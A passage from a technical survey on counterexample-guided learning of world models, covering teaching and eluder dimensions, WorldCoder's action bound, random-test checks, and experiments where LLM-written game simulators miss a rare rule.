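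History-bounded counterexamples can also help a learner with limited memory. Such a learner may discover late in the stream that its target is finite, after forgetting most of the examples. It can find out how large the earlier examples were by testing which forbidden behaviours the verifier returns. It then checks every behaviour up to that size and recovers the ones it forgot. With arbitrary counterexamples it could still check behaviours one at a time, but it wouldn't know when to stop. So for learners with limited memory, each kind of counterexample makes some classes learnable that the other doesn't.

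### How few examples could be enough

If the class is finite, the loop always ends. Jha and Seshia relate how soon it ends to the *teaching dimension*, which measures how many examples a helpful teacher needs. Each target has a smallest set of labelled inputs that fits it and no other hypothesis, and the teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. For a whole-number cut-off $t$, the teacher needs at most two examples, a load of $t-1$ that holds and a load of $t$ that doesn't. An adversary who chooses the examples can force a number of mistakes that grows with $\log t$.

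Each example refutes some of the wrong hypotheses, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together refute them all. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

Jha and Seshia's statement that the loop needs at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension is true if the examples alone have to single out the target, but not if the verifier can also confirm a correct program. On the warehouse floor with at most one slippery cell, the teaching dimension is 1,000, because a teacher needs all 1,000 labels to show that no cell is slippery. But a learner that first submits the floor with no slippery cells needs at most one counterexample.

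## World models written as code by language models: when the check is only a sample

Trying programs in order of length would take far too long to find any realistic simulator, so systems such as OPINE-World have a language model write a program and repair it whenever it contradicts a recorded transition. This loop is guaranteed to end with a correct program only if some program in the class matches the world, each repair agrees with all the evidence so far, and the check finds an error whenever the program has one. Recent experiments cast doubt on each of these assumptions.

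### Repair loops in practice

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early system in which a language model debugged its own simulators using feedback. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers later versions for websites and board games. A program can be rerun exactly, and people can read and test it, unlike a language model that predicts each next state directly.

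*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) keeps most of the theoretical loop. The agent takes a few random actions and records what happens. GPT-4 then writes two Python functions, one for the next state and one for the reward. Together, they must reproduce every recorded transition and allow some route to a reward. If they don't, GPT-4 receives the failed cases and revises the code. A planner then follows the route, and the agent adds what happens to the record. This is the optimistic planning described earlier, but with one program instead of all the surviving simulators.

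In one test, the agent had to fetch a box from behind a locked door. An early program predicted that the agent could walk through the door. Later ones predicted that it could pick up the key by stepping onto it, or pick up the box while still holding the key. The plans based on these predictions failed, and each failure gave a counterexample. The agent had a correct program after at most 100 actions, whereas a standard reinforcement learning method still failed after 300 million. WorldCoder also failed when Tang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the program contain a route to a reward.

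In *CASSANDRA* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini writes a first program from a game's documentation and then revises it against 300 transitions from 84 recorded runs. Half of the transitions are failed actions, which help the language model learn when an action is possible. The evidence is a fixed batch, so no planner searches the revised program for new counterexamples at this stage. Another system, TheoryCoder, plans with abstract actions such as "move to" and uses a learned Python program to work out the individual steps.

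### WorldCoder's bound on the number of actions

Tang and colleagues proved a bound on how many actions their agent needs to reach its goal. They call a set of recorded transitions mutually independent if, for each one, some program in the class gets it wrong and all the others right. Let $K$ be the size of the largest such set, and let $D$ be the greatest distance between any two states, measured in steps along the shortest route. The bound is

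$$D\,(K+1).$$

The argument is that a plan either reaches the goal or produces a counterexample within $D$ steps. Each counterexample enlarges the independent set, which can't have more than $K$ members.

This proof has a gap, because a new counterexample can make the old ones no longer independent. Suppose a crate moves if a robot pushes it with a force of at least $t$, where $t$ is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The learner submits the smallest $t$ that fits the record, and the planner picks the gentlest push that should work. If the true $t$ is 1,000, the robot fails 999 times before the crate moves. Yet $K$ is only 2. Any program that correctly predicts that a push of 2 fails also predicts that a push of 1 fails, so those two failures can't both belong to an independent set. With $D = 1$, the formula gives a limit of three pushes, but the robot needs 1,000.

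The eluder dimension, $E$, closes this gap because it requires each counterexample to be independent only of the earlier ones. For the crate, $E$ is 999. $D$ also needs replacing, because a wrong program may omit a real shortcut, so the agent takes a much longer route. If no plan takes more than $P$ steps and each attempt starts afresh, the agent needs at most $P(E+1)$ actions. For the crate, this bound is exactly 1,000.

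$E$ is infinite for the class of all Python programs, because a program can store any finite table of answers. So the theorem can't explain why 100 actions were enough to fetch the box. GPT-4's knowledge of keys and doors is a more likely reason. Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results on the puzzle game Sokoban, although their agent also learned to use teleporters they had added to the game.

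### Random tests in place of an equivalence query

WorldCoder's agent learns that its program is wrong only when something unexpected happens. To find errors before acting, a system needs a substitute for the equivalence query, which nobody can answer for a complicated environment. The random tests that Angluin proposed can serve this purpose. In round $i$, the learner tries its model on

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

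random inputs, rounded up. Any input the model gets wrong is a counterexample, and the learner accepts the model if there are none.

A model that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes $q$ tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon q}$. The formula makes $q$ large enough to keep this probability below $\delta/2^i$ in round $i$. Since $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \delta/8 + \dots$ is at most $\delta$, the learner has probability at least $1-\delta$ of never accepting a model that is wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of inputs, however many rounds there are. If the number of tests stayed the same, the total risk would grow with every round.

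For an error of 1% ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and a confidence of 95% ($\delta = 0.05$), the learner needs 369 tests in the first round, 439 in the second and 508 in the third. If it predicts by majority vote over a million candidates, it receives at most 19 counterexamples, so it finishes by round 20, after at most about 20,600 tests.

The tests must be new in each round. Some systems reuse the transitions that the language model saw while writing the program, which gives a much weaker guarantee. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) compares the two practices. If the program is final before anyone draws the $N$ test games, then with 95% confidence a program that passes all of them errs in at most about $3/N$ of random games. If the program may depend on the tests, the bound also grows with the program's length. For a program of 10,000 bits, the bound drops below 100%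 only after more than 6,900 games.

### A rule that the tests never showed

Aguilar Martín's main experiment, from July 2026, used the same 40 random games to write and test a simulator. The game is a version of chess on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. An added rule gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. GPT-5.4 mini received the 40 games and all the rules except this one, wrote the simulator, and could revise it up to five times. A simulator that reproduced every transition in the sample passed, and a planner then used it to play against a planner with the true rules.

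The added rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. If a rule decides a fraction $r$ of random games, the chance that $N$ games contain no example of it is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

For 40 games this is 36%. Even 40 fresh games would guarantee only that errors occur in at most about 7.5% of random games, so a rule of this kind could still be missing.

Moving the limit makes the rule more or less likely to show up in random games:

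| Move limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Chance that 80 games miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 13% |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 40% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 59% |

When the move limit rose from 30 to 100, the share of games that reached it fell from 44% to 7% for random players but rose from 18% to 28% for planners. The tests therefore rarely cover the rule when the limit is late, although the rule still matters to planners.

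Nine of the 20 simulators passed, all based on samples that contained no game decided by the rule. The ten simulators based on samples with such a game all failed, and the remaining simulator got other rules wrong. With the nine that passed, the planner scored 34.5%, counting a draw as half a win. A planner with the true rules scored 49.9% in the matching games. When GPT-5.4 mini received the complete rules, all 20 simulators passed and the planner scored 47.1%.

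Those nine simulators may have had other small faults. To measure the effect of the rule alone, Aguilar Martín wrote a simulator by hand that lacked only that rule. It was right about at least 98% of the positions in the planner's search, yet the planner scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a planner using the true rules. Each figure comes from 2,400 games. The simulator treats every game that reaches the limit as a draw, so a planner with fewer pieces may try to reach the limit and lose.

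This experiment tests the assumption that the check is complete, under conditions Aguilar Martín designed to make a sample fail. Rules that are both rare in random play and important to planners may be uncommon. Aguilar Martín tried several extra rules in Connect Four, and all those that strongly affected play also decided at least 12% of random games, so forty games would almost certainly reveal such a rule. For tic-tac-toe, a complete check is easy. One simulator that had passed the random test was also right about all 5,478 reachable positions, except for a convention about finished games that no planner uses.

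When the sample contains no example of a rule, programs with and without that rule give the same answers on every test, so no learner can tell them apart from the sample. The mistake bound still holds, because the incomplete check only delays the counterexample until the planner loses a game. A consistent learner would then correct its program.

### Evidence that the language model didn't use

GPT-5.4 didn't make that correction. In a second set of experiments, Aguilar Martín gave the full model and the mini version between 40 and 200 games, and supplied new ones after each revision. All 120 simulators lacked the rule, even though there is only a 0.6% chance that 200 games contain no example of it.

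Part of the problem was that the system cut each error message to 200 characters and left out the correct values. The prompt also showed only the first 30 transitions, but the rule can't apply until move 100. The language model therefore had hardly any chance to see the evidence in the games.

Aguilar Martín then corrected the feedback and ran the experiment 12 more times, six with each model. The messages now showed that the winner should receive 1 and the loser $-1$ where the simulator had given both players 0. All 12 simulators still lacked the rule. Nine stayed at about 99.9% accuracy, with errors only where the rule applied. The other three ended with accuracies between 11% and 59%.

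More examples didn't solve the problem. With 54 real examples of the rule and 12 rounds of revision, both models reached 95.9% accuracy but still didn't add the rule. Artificial positions made things worse, and the full model's accuracy fell to 0.4%. But when the instructions stated the rule, GPT-5.4 mini wrote it correctly at the first attempt. Python can therefore express the rule and the language model can write it, but the assumption of a consistent refit failed.

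This may be because the language model treated the written rules as complete. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatches but concluded that its draw "already matched the specification". A learner that never questions the written rules has a smaller hypothesis class, which excludes the truth if a rule is missing. The same mistake can then recur forever, and no mistake bound applies.

A program can always stay consistent with the record by storing each failed position as an exception, but the next game to reach the limit would probably end in a new position and produce another counterexample. A consistent learner needs few corrections only if it also generalizes well, for example by preferring short programs. Aguilar Martín found the same failure in a few runs with Qwen3-Coder but notes that stronger models may yet learn such rules.

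### Testing on the planner's games

Beacon, another game in the study, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn, the player chooses between two moves. The player's type determines which move is safe, and the other loses at once. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, which the moves have already revealed.

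Aguilar Martín wrote a program for this game that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round and then reports the opposite. Two random players both survive 16 turns only about once in 65,000 games, so the program passed a test of 2,000 random games with no errors in 8,156 checks. A planner that relied on it lost all 1,200 of its games, whereas two planners with the correct program always draw.

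Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that knew the true rules was enough to expose the error. More generally, suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of the $N$ test games comes from such a reference planner. If the program was final before the tests, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, one that passes has errors that turn up in at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda N}$$

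of the reference planner's games. With 600 games, half of them from the planner, and 95% confidence, the limit is just under 1%. A planner that runs on the faulty program may visit different positions, however, and the formula doesn't cover those.

This kind of testing also revealed the missing rule in the chess experiment. The simulator's accuracy fell slightly below 100% on games played by capable planners, so it no longer passed, but the language model still didn't add the rule. Better-chosen tests make the check more complete, but they don't ensure that the revised simulator fits the counterexamples they find.

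### A program that matches the world exactly

If the program computes the same function as the true dynamics, a planner has no errors to exploit. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues tested this case in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (September 2026). They used three simulated worlds, one of which is a software team with a backlog, bugs and technical debt, where every four units of debt can cause an extra bug. A small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote a simulator of each world from its written rules. The simulators matched a hand-written reference exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps. When the same language model predicted each next state directly, none of the 24 runs was correct at every step.

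The planner searched a few steps ahead in each model and then acted in the real version of the software team's world:

| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning with the true dynamics | 7.5 |
| Planning with the exact program | 7.5 |
| A fixed rule of thumb, without planning | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Planning with the language model's direct predictions | 0.0 |

The theory predicts the equal scores at the top, since identical predictions lead to identical plans. The zero is harder to interpret because direct prediction was so slow that the planner looked two steps ahead instead of three, and because the system treated unreadable replies as "nothing changes".

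A separate comparison used models trained on 10,000 recorded transitions. Planning with a model that looked up the most similar recorded transition scored 5.7. Two other trained models had similar accuracy, but one predicted 75% of test transitions correctly and led to a planning score of 5.6, while the other, a neural network, predicted 70% correctly and led to a score of $-2.6$, worse than random actions. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a planner will do, because the result also depends on where the errors are.

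The check behind Schwoebel and colleagues' "verified" programs is much weaker than an equivalence query. It establishes that, on test inputs, a program runs and respects some declared limits. A second language model may also review the program. When a smaller language model wrote the programs, this check accepted all of them, although none followed every branch of the rules correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues found the exact match by comparing programs with the hand-written reference, which someone modelling a new environment wouldn't have.

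As a substitute, they compared 30 programs with one another. Disagreement with the majority identified every error in 900 checks. Comparison works only if the programs make different mistakes. All 12 of Aguilar Martín's simulators lacked the same rule, so a majority vote would not have revealed the omission.

The exact match also depended on the rules being simple. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy was 100% for worlds with four interacting rules, 53% for eight and 15% for 16. When it had no written rules and had to work from transitions produced by random actions, its program got only 43% of test transitions right. A model with 30 billion parameters did no better. Random actions rarely build up enough debt to show exactly how debt causes bugs, which leaves many different rules consistent with the recorded transitions.

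In a further experiment, a list of 108 candidate rules replaced the language model. The true rule was on the list, and each observation removed every candidate that contradicted it, so only the choice of observations was left to vary. A majority vote over such a list makes at most six mistakes, but any number of uninformative observations can occur between them.

Schwoebel and colleagues tried five true rules. With random actions, two were still undetermined when the experiment ended. An agent that chose actions to separate the remaining candidates identified the true rule after 11.2 transitions on average. It did so by deliberately building up debt, which a planner that only maximizes its score has a reason to avoid because debt lowers the score.
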